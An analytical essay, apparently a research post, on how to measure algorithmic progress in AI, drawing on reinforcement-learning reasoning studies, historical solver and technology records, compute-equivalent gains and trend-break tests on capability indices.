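They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school problems it had solved, they found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24.

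Training can raise a model's accuracy on one attempt while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each of them 2% of the time. If training raises the first to 90% and drops the second to zero, accuracy on one attempt rises from 2% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers used it at the time, added no fundamentally new reasoning. Fine-tuning a small model on a stronger model's reasoning did expand the range of problems the small model could solve. They left open whether much longer training would change the result.

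Several replies suggest that reinforcement learning can give a model abilities its base model lacks. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours and reported solution strategies beyond the base model's. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes another 2025 experiment, in which researchers taught a model to compute two functions separately but withheld all examples of one applied to the result of the other. Reinforcement learning taught the model to combine them, and the skill carried over to new settings.

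Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both effects in the same model. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 mathematics problems. On most mathematics tests, the trained model did better than the base model with one attempt and worse with 1,024, as Yue and colleagues had found. On a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training raised accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. That doesn't prove the approach was new, since 16 attempts can easily miss a rare one. They also proved that a model can solve more problems within a fixed number of attempts just by using rare strategies more often.

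Chess allows a closer look because a computer can judge every move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on human games, then on puzzles with reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened correct moves that the models already preferred. On hard puzzles, it brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced some wrong ones.

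Qu argues that the answer depends on what the base model can do before reinforcement learning. In tests on three small language models, some could reliably carry out every component of a task but learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. They began to learn from it after a modest amount of training on worked examples that combined the components.

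The size of the gain also depends on pre-training. Shen and colleagues found that chess models with a lower pre-training loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and that models trained on more games improved faster. The pattern also held for a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. Reinforcement learning for reasoning therefore looks like a scale-dependent innovation, and part of the jump to o1 came from progress in pre-training that had not yet shown up in ordinary test scores.

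### Scaling after the invention

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a chart in which its AIME score rose smoothly with the logarithm of the compute spent on reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues tested whether developers could predict such curves in advance. They fitted the equation

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R* is the share of problems solved after *C* units of reinforcement learning compute, *R*₀ is the starting share, and *A* is the ceiling. *C*-mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the result at 100,000.

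The prediction applies to only one recipe at a time. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison, and some methods that led early had lower ceilings. A developer can forecast the gains from an existing method, but the next improvement to it may change the curve.

The evidence is also narrow. Khatri and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of two, or a little more for a larger model, and fitted their curves to problems from the same collection as the training data. Cheng and colleagues also extended their runs to nearly twice the compute and found predictions reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning. Meta reports smooth gains in a commercial model, including on tasks that were not in the model's training data.

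Whether improvement looks smooth can also depend on how it is measured. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents to play two video games. A rating based on which agent did better in each game rose predictably over a hundredfold increase in compute, but the average game score did not. They doubt that every task has a scaling law.

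The invention was fairly sudden and the scaling that followed was fairly smooth, but the scaling was unusually fast because developers started from so little compute. Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts that a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised o1's AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while the same increase in thinking time raised it from about 20% to 80%. He calculates that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning helps about as much as a threefold increase in thinking time. Despite this poor return, OpenAI could scale up reinforcement learning without using much more compute overall. If reinforcement learning took 1% as much compute as pre-training for o1, a tenfold increase for its successor, o3, would have raised total training compute by only about 9%.

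An analyst who sees total training compute rise by 9% and scores rise sharply will therefore credit nearly all of the improvement to better algorithms, when much of it came from applying ten times as much compute to an invention OpenAI already had. In a more extreme case, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by concentrating on post-training for a smaller model. Some of the faster rise in Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, which roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, may have the same explanation.

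Such cheap increases can't continue forever. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* predicted in 2025 that if the compute used for reinforcement learning kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with total training compute within perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about 4× a year. Ord thought in November 2025 that xAI had already reached that point with Grok 4, and that other companies could scale up reinforcement learning by at most another factor of 10 or 100 before the cost became prohibitive.

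Both forecasts are about how much more compute would help with the methods of 2025. They don't rule out gains from better recipes or stronger base models. Meta reported in April 2026 that its rebuilt pre-training process reached the same capabilities as its previous one with less than a tenth of the compute. If Shen and colleagues' results hold for large models, an improvement like that would also make the same amount of reinforcement learning achieve more.

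## Jumps in older algorithms and technologies

Language models have had only a handful of major inventions since 2017, too few to show how often an invention breaks a trend. Older fields have longer records, some going back to the 1940s or much earlier.

### Textbook algorithms

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) gathered 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Each family contains the methods for one exactly defined problem, such as sorting a list. The number of steps a method needs grows with the size of the problem, *n*. Sherry and Thompson counted a new method as an improvement only if it slowed that growth in the worst case.

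One family of algorithms finds the stretch of a list of numbers that has the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, took about *n*³ steps. Within two years researchers found methods that took *n*² and then *n* log *n*, and in 1982 Jay Kadane found one that took *n*. For a list of a million numbers, the three improvements cut the number of steps by factors of roughly 1,000,000, 50,000 and 20. No further improvement of this kind is possible, because any method has to read the whole list.

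Algorithm families had an average of 1.44 improvements after the first algorithm. About half of them gained little or nothing, so the rest can't have averaged many more than three improvements each. But 14% of families improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because a new algorithm replaced one whose number of steps grew exponentially with the size of the problem. These yearly rates are averages over long periods, and most years brought no improvement.

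The rates also depend on the size of the problem.

| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

In the family of algorithms that find the nearest match to an item, the total gain is 15× for a hundred items and about 4 million× for a hundred million. As with the Transformer, users gain more as they move to larger problems, even though these algorithms were invented decades ago.

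This record makes algorithmic progress look like a few large steps, but its counting rule would have hidden gradual progress. The rule excludes refinements that halve the running time, save memory or let many processors share the work. The Transformer would do badly under this rule, because its parallel training wouldn't count and attention scales worse with the length of a text than recurrence does. The 2024 equation for language models had the opposite bias, since it could only produce a smooth rate of progress.

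### Linear programming solvers

A linear program is a problem of finding the best values for a set of quantities, such as how much of each fuel a refinery should make, when the goal and all the limits are weighted sums of those quantities. In a mixed-integer program, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder. For decades, companies have sold software that solves both kinds of problem. Researchers can run old versions of this software on new computers to separate the gains due to better algorithms from those due to better hardware.

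Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind two leading solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, recounts the history of linear programming in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012). By the mid-1980s, after nearly 40 years of work, people in the field thought that the subject had matured and that only faster machines would help. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a new approach, which also revived interest in the old one. Between 1988 and 2004, algorithms became 3,300 times faster and machines 1,600 times faster. Bixby saw essentially no further improvement in the standard algorithms from then until 2012. The algorithms therefore improved by about 1.7× a year for 16 years, with little progress before or after. A forecast that extended the recent trend would have been far too low in 1985 and far too high in 2004.

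The most celebrated theoretical advance did not cause any of this. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid algorithm can solve linear programs without the exponential worst case of the usual method. Under Sherry and Thompson's rule, that is the largest kind of improvement. But programmers soon gave up on the algorithm, and *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that no version of it has ever performed satisfactorily in practice.

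Bixby tested twelve versions of CPLEX, released from 1991 to 2007, on 1,892 real mixed-integer programs, using identical machines. He multiplied the speedups between successive versions and got a total of more than 29,000×. Hernandez and Brown describe the trend on this benchmark as a "surprisingly consistent" doubling every 13 months over 21 years. They attribute some of the smoothness to averaging over many problems.

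The gains from individual upgrades were much less even. One gave nearly 5.5× and another, in 1998, more than 10×, so two of the eleven upgrades supplied almost two-fifths of the total log gain. The 1998 jump came from 30 years of already published theory rather than a new discovery. This theory included cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out fractional answers without losing any whole-number ones. Commercial solvers used almost none of it until the CPLEX team set out to add as much as possible in a single version. Bixby thinks the top researchers of the time would have said the result was impossible.

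*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes the progress of these solvers to decades of small improvements rather than to any single technique. This is compatible with the 1998 jump, because many small improvements can reach users on the same day. OpenAI's o1 was a partly similar case, since most of its ingredients had been public for some time.

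The 29,000× figure is uncertain. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold et al., 2022) cites a direct comparison of the 1991 and 2007 versions that found a speedup of only 67.9×, or a doubling every 32 months. The time limit probably explains part of the gap. The 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within 30,000 seconds, and counting each failure as 30,000 seconds understates how slow it was. Multiplying the speedups between successive versions reduces this bias, but each of those speedups is measured on a different set of problems.

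Koch and colleagues compared the best solvers of about 2001 with those of 2020. Algorithms had become about 9 times faster for linear programs and 50 times faster for mixed-integer ones, while hardware had become about 20 times faster. The 50× figure includes only problems that the old solvers could finish within a day. Of the 240 problems in the newest test collection, the old solvers failed on 149 even with a modern computer, and the new ones solved those in 104 seconds on average. By changing the time limit and the penalty for failure, Koch and colleagues could get speedups from 37× to 8,125× on the same collection.

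They also describe how a single problem typically goes from unsolvable to solved, almost always because of a better algorithm, and then takes steadily less time to solve until it is trivial. Average progress over hundreds of problems can therefore be smooth even though people who need one particular problem solved see a sudden jump.

The solver record is probably the most like AI of the older records. Commercial teams improved a product with many interacting parts, and Koch and colleagues found, as Gundlach and colleagues did with the Transformer, that the gains from separate parts don't simply combine. But the solver tests hold hardware fixed, so they can't show whether an invention becomes more valuable as developers spend more on computing.

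### Progress in six domains

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, examined logic problems, games, factoring, physics simulation, optimisation and machine learning. She found that better algorithms had generally contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. Improvements were mostly incremental, and progress was fairly smooth over periods of years. She warns that some of her examples, including mixed-integer solvers, had attracted attention because they improved so fast. She puts more trust in competitions, where organisers choose the tests in advance.

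One such competition is for satisfiability solvers, which look for a way to make a logical formula true. On problems that appeared in consecutive contests between 2007 and 2011, the best solvers needed on average 19% less time each year. After two years, the time needed for an individual problem could be anywhere from almost nothing to as long as before, with all the values in between about equally common. Separate records include a formula that took more than 3,000 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 1996, although it is unclear what hardware was used.

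Ho and colleagues describe a later test that supports Grace's comparison with hardware. Solvers from 2019 on computers from about 1999 solved roughly as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 computers.

Grace's conclusion about machine learning held up less well. Progress there seemed to be slowing steeply when measured in percentage points of accuracy, though she pointed out that this measure can mislead, because one more point may matter much more to a user at 90% than at 30%. By 2017, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, had added a note that the field had since made much more progress.

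### Chip density

Transistor density is the standard example of a steady trend built from separate inventions. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the forecast to every two years, and OpenAI uses that figure to compare efficiency trends.

No single technique could have kept transistor density rising. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and they switched to shorter wavelengths several times to print smaller features. By 2007, the insulating layer inside a transistor had become so thin that current leaked through it, and Intel replaced it with a hafnium-based material. A few years later, Intel turned the flat channel that carries the current into an upright fin, which allowed further shrinking. Each change took years of research, yet none stands out much on a chart of transistor density.

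Planning accounts for part of this regularity. The American chip industry published technology roadmaps from the early 1990s, and an international version continued until 2016. The roadmaps listed how small each feature would have to be up to 15 years ahead, and which requirements nobody yet knew how to meet. Makers of lenses, light sources and chemicals therefore knew what to have ready and when, and researchers could start on a replacement long before the old method failed. Printing with extreme ultraviolet light arrived more than a decade late, but chipmakers kept shrinking circuits in the meantime by exposing each layer several times with the older light.

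AI developers have no shared schedule like this for algorithms. They keep many of their methods secret, and nobody publishes a list of the inventions needed by 2030 to sustain the efficiency trend. Chip density shows that separate inventions can produce a steady trend, but it is weak evidence that they will do so without coordination.

Even this trend looks steady only by some measures. Bixby noted in 2012 that individual processors were improving relatively little and that most of the extra power came from putting more of them on each chip. Density kept rising, but a program that could use only one processor benefited little.

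### Discontinuities in technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) deliberately searched for breaks in trends. The researchers began with about ninety suggestions, many from replies to questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). They ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

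The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 is 200 units higher, which would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took 5, so the jump is 95 years. They recorded jumps of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. They also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

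*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 jumps of 10 years or more in 20 of the 38 trends studied, but most were in trends too short or noisy for the jump to be clear. Only ten events, all described there, caused a jump that was both large and robust. They include an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, nuclear weapons and a ceramic superconductor. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. On average, these jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

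AI Impacts treats the 32% as a loose upper bound, because people had suggested these cases as ones that looked discontinuous. In the forum discussion *a prior for technological discontinuities*, one participant counted big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that about 4 would prove large and robust. Someone replied that even 4 might be too many.

The number and size of jumps depended heavily on the measure chosen. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Nuclear weapons raised energy per kilogram of explosive by about 7,000 years of progress, but the researchers found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. The first transatlantic telegraph cable put short messages about 2,000 years ahead of trend, but it transmitted so slowly that a message of more than about 1,400 words would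 have arrived sooner by ship. The size of a jump can also depend on the scale used. In Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress*, Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth is a jump of 1 year when measured by the time to go round the world, and 27.5 years when measured by the logarithm of that time.

A jump can also come from steady progress in something the chart leaves out. Aeroplanes improved gradually from 1903 but couldn't cross the Atlantic nonstop until 1919. By then they were about four times as fast as the fastest liners, so the record speed for crossing the ocean jumped as soon as they had enough range.

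Grace also counted 15 trends with a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before ceramic materials appeared and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. She describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, forecasters who assume the old growth rate will resume after a jump will often predict too little progress.

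Two of the trends were in AI, and neither had a jump of 10 years. One was the rating of chess programs, which had risen by about 50 points a year for decades. It was about four years ahead of trend in 2008, when Deep Rybka 3 took the lead. But the organisation that kept the ratings also moved to faster computers that year, which added about 120 points.

The other was image recognition. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet made errors on about 15% of images in a major contest, while its rivals made errors on about 25%. Grace's 2013 paper quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun as saying that the whole field was stunned. AI Impacts nevertheless put AlexNet only a few years ahead of the trend, which it extrapolated from just two earlier years of results.

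A threshold of 10 years of progress is very demanding. At the 2.7× a year that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, it requires a gain of about 20,000×. The table converts some of the estimates from earlier sections into years of progress at that rate.

| Invention | Estimated gain | Years of progress at 2.7× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 1.3 |
| Reasoning training, on selected benchmarks | 10× | 2.3 |
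| Transformer, at 2017 compute | 77× | 4.4 |
| InstructGPT, on human preference | 130× | 4.9 |
| Transformer, at 2023 compute | 352× | 5.9 |

None of these would count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition, even on the highest estimates. An invention can be worth several years of progress to the company that has it and still not appear in a study that uses this definition.

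## Gains that have no finite compute equivalent

Every estimate so far of an invention's compute-equivalent gain has been finite, though often doubtful. Some critics of the yearly rate argue that certain inventions have no finite equivalent, because they let AI do things that older methods could not have done with any amount of compute. This is possible in principle, and the definition of a compute-equivalent gain shows when it happens.

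### When the old method levels off

Suppose a developer spends compute *C* on the old method and gets a score of *s*. The gain is *C* divided by the compute that the new method needs for the same score:

$$\text{gain}(C) = \frac{C}{C_{\text{new}}(s)}$$

Gundlach and colleagues define the gain in this way. The calculation starts from a score that the old method has reached, so the result is finite as long as the new method can reach it too. Critics usually start from the other end. They look at a new model with an impressive score and ask what the old method would have needed to match it:

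$$\text{gain}(s) = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(s)}{C_{\text{new}}(s)}$$

If the old method's score levels off, the numerator of this fraction is defined only for scores below that ceiling. Gundlach and colleagues list this as an edge case in which the gain may be undefined for some targets. People loosely describe such targets as needing "infinite" compute.

Suppose an old method scores 60*C*/(*C* + 1) per cent and a new one scores 90*C*/(*C* + 1) per cent, where *C* is compute in any convenient unit. As compute grows, the old method's score approaches a ceiling of 60% and the new one's approaches 90%.

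| Target score | Old method's compute | New method's compute | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 0.50 | 2× |
| 50% | 5 | 1.25 | 4× |
| 55% | 11 | 1.57 | 7× |
| 59% | 59 | 1.90 | 31× |
| 59.9% | 599 | 1.99 | 301× |
| 59.99% | 5,999 | 2.00 | 3,001× |
| 60% or more | No amount is enough | 2.00 or more | Undefined |

The new method reaches 60% with only 2 units of compute. The gain rises so steeply near that score because the old method needs ever more compute for its last fraction of a point. As a result, an analyst who measures 59% with an error of 0.9 points either way could report a gain anywhere from 17× to 301×. If scores depended on the square root of compute, the curves would flatten more gradually and every gain in the table would be squared, so the 31× at 59% would become 961×.

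Nobody can observe an infinite gain directly, because it depends on where the old method's scores would eventually have leveled off. If that ceiling were 61% instead of 60%, the scores would change by less than a point in every run of up to 10 units of compute, but the gain at a target of 60% would be 30× instead of infinite.

### Ceilings in real data

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found a similar explosion among models that label photographs from ImageNet, the collection used in the contest that AlexNet won in 2012. The paper estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given accuracy had fallen, and the rate depended on the accuracy chosen. The last column converts the paper's halving times into yearly factors.

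| Target accuracy | Halving time of required compute | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | About 250,000× |

Only the best recent models had reached about 88%, and early ones might have needed "arbitrary amounts of compute" to reach it. An easy target has the opposite bias. Early models could have reached it with moderately more compute, so little of the gain is attributed to better algorithms.

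To avoid choosing one target, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a single equation to all the accuracies:

$$\text{accuracy} = \sigma(C)\,\sigma(D), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *C* and *D* are the logarithms of effective compute and effective data, and both can rise with the calendar year. This gave a halving time of about nine months. But the equation has a ceiling of its own. Since σ(*C*) can never exceed 1, accuracy can never exceed σ(*D*), however much compute a developer uses. With the methods of 2012 and AlexNet's 1.28 million images, the fitted values put that limit at about 86%. On this equation, then, an accuracy of 88% has no compute equivalent for those methods and that dataset. About 28 times as many images would raise the limit to 88%, so a gain that is infinite in compute alone can be finite if the old method may also use more data. (Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their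 equation may fail far from the data they fitted.)

The Transformer's gain over the LSTM does seem to have a finite compute equivalent. Gundlach and colleagues fitted the unavoidable loss separately for each architecture and got close to 1.9 for both. With enough compute, an LSTM would therefore reach any loss that a Transformer can, so the gain grows with scale but stays finite. Even if the LSTM's loss levelled off at 2.0, the difference would hardly matter in practice, because on their curve a Transformer needs more than 10³¹ FLOP to reach 2.0. A much higher LSTM floor would matter, and experiments on such small models can't rule one out.

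For reasoning models, the clearest evidence of ceilings concerns the compute that a finished model uses to answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models with far more tokens than testers usually allow. On The Last Ones, a test that counts the milestones a model completes, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving, apparently because it lacked the ability to get further. The newer Mythos Preview levelled off at a much higher score. On some other tests, the models were still improving at the largest token budgets tried. In METR's chart for GPT-5, GPT-4o similarly levels off at tasks of about ten minutes, while GPT-5 gets past two hours. More thinking time evidently can't make an old model match a new one, but these results don't show whether a much larger model trained by the old method could have done so.

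An old method can also hit a ceiling because it is used badly. Plain GPT-3 might not have matched InstructGPT on human preference at any size, but GPT-3 with a good prompt came closer. Much of the apparently unbounded gain therefore depends on comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 without a good prompt. The lower bounds that Davidson and colleagues calculated for post-training methods can't show whether a gain is finite, since "over 20×" is true of both a 25× gain and an infinite one.

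### What critics say an efficiency figure leaves out

Steven Byrnes excludes the most in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, where he sets aside human feedback, long reasoning and the training behind it, tools, and multimodality (the ability to handle images or sound as well as text). He thinks these are important but have little to do with claims that training becomes several times more efficient each year. He doesn't argue that their gains are infinite.

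Multimodality fits the formal condition best of the changes on his list. A text-only model can't see photographs, so it will score near 25% on four-choice questions about them, and a larger text-only model will do no better, except on questions whose wording gives the answer away.

Byrnes has a separate category for methods that let models work with long texts. The original Transformer could in principle process a text of any length, but past a fairly short length it would have needed so much memory that the chips would have sat almost idle. Multi-query attention made longer texts practical in 2019 with some loss of quality, and later variants recovered most of that loss. YaRN adapts a model trained mostly on short texts so that it needs much less training on long ones. Byrnes doesn't know how to quantify any of this. Counting operations might show almost no gain from a method even if the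 developer could not have trained the model without it. Gundlach and colleagues similarly concede that progress is better described along several axes, including stability, capability and the cost of running a model, than by a single efficiency figure.

Vladimir Nesov, a critic of forecasts based on effective compute, objects to multiplying gains together even when each one is finite. He imagines a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after. If it started with equal amounts of each, it now grows ten times as much fruit, not 1,000 times as much. Nesov argues that many algorithmic improvements similarly apply only to the models and tests that matter at the time. Better filtering of training text may stop helping once models are large enough to need all the available text. If models come to learn most useful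 skills through reinforcement learning, earlier reductions in loss may matter less.

Someone who replied to Nesov accepted this in principle but doubted it matters much in practice, because the Transformer, Chinchilla scaling and probably reasoning training all continue to help at larger scales. That is a good answer for those three but a weaker one for data, which accounted for most of the gain in Patel and Han's experiments. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that filtering helps at small scale but that with enough compute, not filtering works best.

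*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates how much AI systems could speed up AI research with a fixed supply of compute. It concludes that progress averaged over a year won't be 30 times faster than it has been recently without a major paradigm shift that allows massive progress "without significant increases in effective compute". A reader objected that this is contradictory, because more capable AI means more effective compute by definition, unless no amount of compute would let the old paradigm match the new one, in which case the increase is infinite.

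The reply in defense of the post gave a finite answer that depends on the unit. If each doubling of compute in a new paradigm improved AI as much as a 1,000-fold increase does today, a gain worth ten orders of magnitude of today's compute would take only three and a third doublings, or about ten times the compute the new paradigm started with. Effective compute would have risen ten-billion-fold measured by the old method, but tenfold measured within the new one. Both figures are finite, but nobody could check the larger one by running the old method, because scaling up a 10²⁶ FLOP training run by that much would take 10³⁶ FLOP.

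### Ways to keep the number finite

Forecasters can avoid many of these problems by replacing single tests with a broad capability scale. An old model that fails every question on a hard test can still be placed on the scale by its results on easier tests. Ho and colleagues built such a scale in 2025. They assumed that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling, which guarantees that every level of capability has a finite compute equivalent. But they also checked their estimate against models that matched earlier ones with less compute. Among 12 models in one band of capability, the compute needed fell about fivefold a year.

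Measuring gains on a broad scale that combines many tests works best for reasoning models, which improved on many of those tests. It works less well for human feedback, whose benefits barely show on many benchmarks. For images, a broad scale gives a finite compute equivalent largely because it averages the new ability with many tests that don't require it. A text-only model could then match the average score and still be unable to read a chart.

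A more cautious approach is to state a gain only for scores that both methods can reach. In the invented example, the gain would be 2× to 7× for scores from 30% to 55%, with no figure for scores above 60%. Gundlach and colleagues did something similar when they compared individual components at a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version of the model reached.

Restricting the comparison to the range both methods reach works well for the Transformer and for Chinchilla scaling, where the old and new curves overlap over a wide range of losses. It gives InstructGPT a gain of at least 130× at the preference level of the largest plain GPT-3, but no figure for the higher levels that larger InstructGPT models reached. For reasoning, the overlap depends on the test. GPT-4o and o1 were 27 points apart on graduate-level science and 65 points apart on competition mathematics, so a tenfold gain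 is easier to defend for the science test. Ho and Berg's estimate also assumes that the curve for ordinary models keeps rising to the reasoning model's score. Forethought notes that no work yet gives a clean formula for how the gain from reasoning training depends on compute. An experiment would be hard to design because this training comes after many other choices about data and pre-training. Reasoning training also probably helps most on tasks unlike the training problems, and nobody has proposed a clear way to measure that benefit. For images, the old and new methods share almost no range above the level of guessing.

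The remaining option is to treat the multiplier as an accounting convention. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* counts an improvement as one doubling of "software" if it is as useful for AI research as running twice as many copies of the same AI. This definition doesn't require the old method to reach the new method's score. Any improvement, including human feedback, image recognition or a future paradigm, can therefore be given a number, provided someone can judge how many extra copies would be equally useful.

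The post starts from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, and shortens this to six months to include post-training. It then shortens it to three, on the grounds that better capabilities are worth more than extra copies. That judgement alone raises the yearly factor from 4× to 16×, and no training run with the old method could test it.

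## Whether measured trends show the jumps

If inventions such as the Transformer and reasoning training mattered as much as critics believe, AI progress should have changed pace when they arrived. A trend break is a date at which the level or slope of a trend changes by more than noise would explain. Researchers have found breaks in several measures of AI progress since 2024, but the dates differ between measures, and most of the estimates come from about two dozen models or fewer.

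### Testing for a break

Under steady progress, a score *y* rises by the same amount *b* each year:

$$y = a + bt$$

To allow for a break at date τ, an analyst adds two terms that apply only from then on:

$$y = a + bt + c + d\,(t - \tau) \qquad \text{for } t \ge \tau$$

Here *c* is a sudden jump and *d* is a change in the yearly rate. The broken line always fits at least as well as the straight one because it has more numbers to adjust, so the analyst has to check that the improvement is larger than chance would produce, or that the broken line predicts new data better.

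With few models, even a large change is hard to confirm. Suppose scores rise by 6 points a year before a break and 12 points a year after it, and a typical model is 2 points off the trend line. Five models on each side of the break, spread over a year, would give an estimated change of 6 points a year with a standard error of 3.6, which is too uncertain to rule out no change. With ten models on each side, spread over two years, the standard error falls to 1.4 and the change is clear.

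Choosing the date of a suspected break after looking at the data makes false alarms more likely. An analyst who tries five dates, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, could have up to a 25% chance of finding at least one break that isn't there.

In their 2024 paper on language models, Ho and colleagues compared the rate of progress before and after each cutoff year from 2016 to 2020. They found a marked difference only for 2017, the year the Transformer appeared. The date is suggestive, but they called the test underpowered, meaning that it could easily miss a real break. The lack of a clear break in the other years is therefore only weak evidence that progress was smooth.

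### Eight curves and four measures

A single benchmark is a poor guide to long trends because models score close to zero when it is new and close to full marks a few years later. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining many benchmarks, 37 of them according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* It assumes that model *m* will get a score on benchmark *j* of

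$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(a_j\,(C_m - D_j)\big)$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is the S-shaped function from the previous section. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The fitting procedure finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

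Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a change of pace in this index and three other measures. These were METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model can complete), an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. Three used straight lines: a single line, a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, and a line that could have one break if the data justified it. The other five allowed progress to speed up gradually, and the steepest of them reached infinity on a finite date.

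To compare the curves, the researchers fitted each one to the early data and measured how far off its predictions were over the next six months. Then they added one more observation and repeated the test. This gives no automatic advantage to a curve with more adjustable parameters, because a curve fitted to noise will predict badly. They also selected the data in four ways, for example using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and reached the same broad conclusions.

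Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

This is stronger evidence that progress sped up than that it did so abruptly at a particular moment, because several of the gradually accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures. Epoch AI also warns that other changes came in the same few months as reasoning models, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. Researchers could draw the line for reasoning models only after such models existed.

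WeirdML showed no acceleration: a single straight line fitted its data best. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions developers had not been training models for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much.

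### The size of the 2024 break

Epoch AI's later figures, which run to June 2026, show the record score among reasoning models rising by 14 index points a year, compared with 6 for other models. These rates are based on 13 reasoning models and 10 others.

Straight lines fitted to these scores are about 5 points apart in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. This jump equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. If both lines are extended to June 2026, the gap grows to about 18 points, and most of that comes from the steeper slope. This fits Ord's account, in which OpenAI started with very little reinforcement learning and could scale it up cheaply.

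The jump can also be converted into compute. Epoch AI describes the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 as about 0.6 units on the original capability scale, and the same improvement is about 12 points on the index. Five points are then roughly 0.23 units. With the slope of 0.168 from the 2025 paper, this gives

$$e^{0.23/0.168} \approx 4$$

so the initial jump was worth about four times as much training compute. That is lower than Ho and Berg's central estimate of 10×, but they had chosen benchmarks on which reasoning helps.

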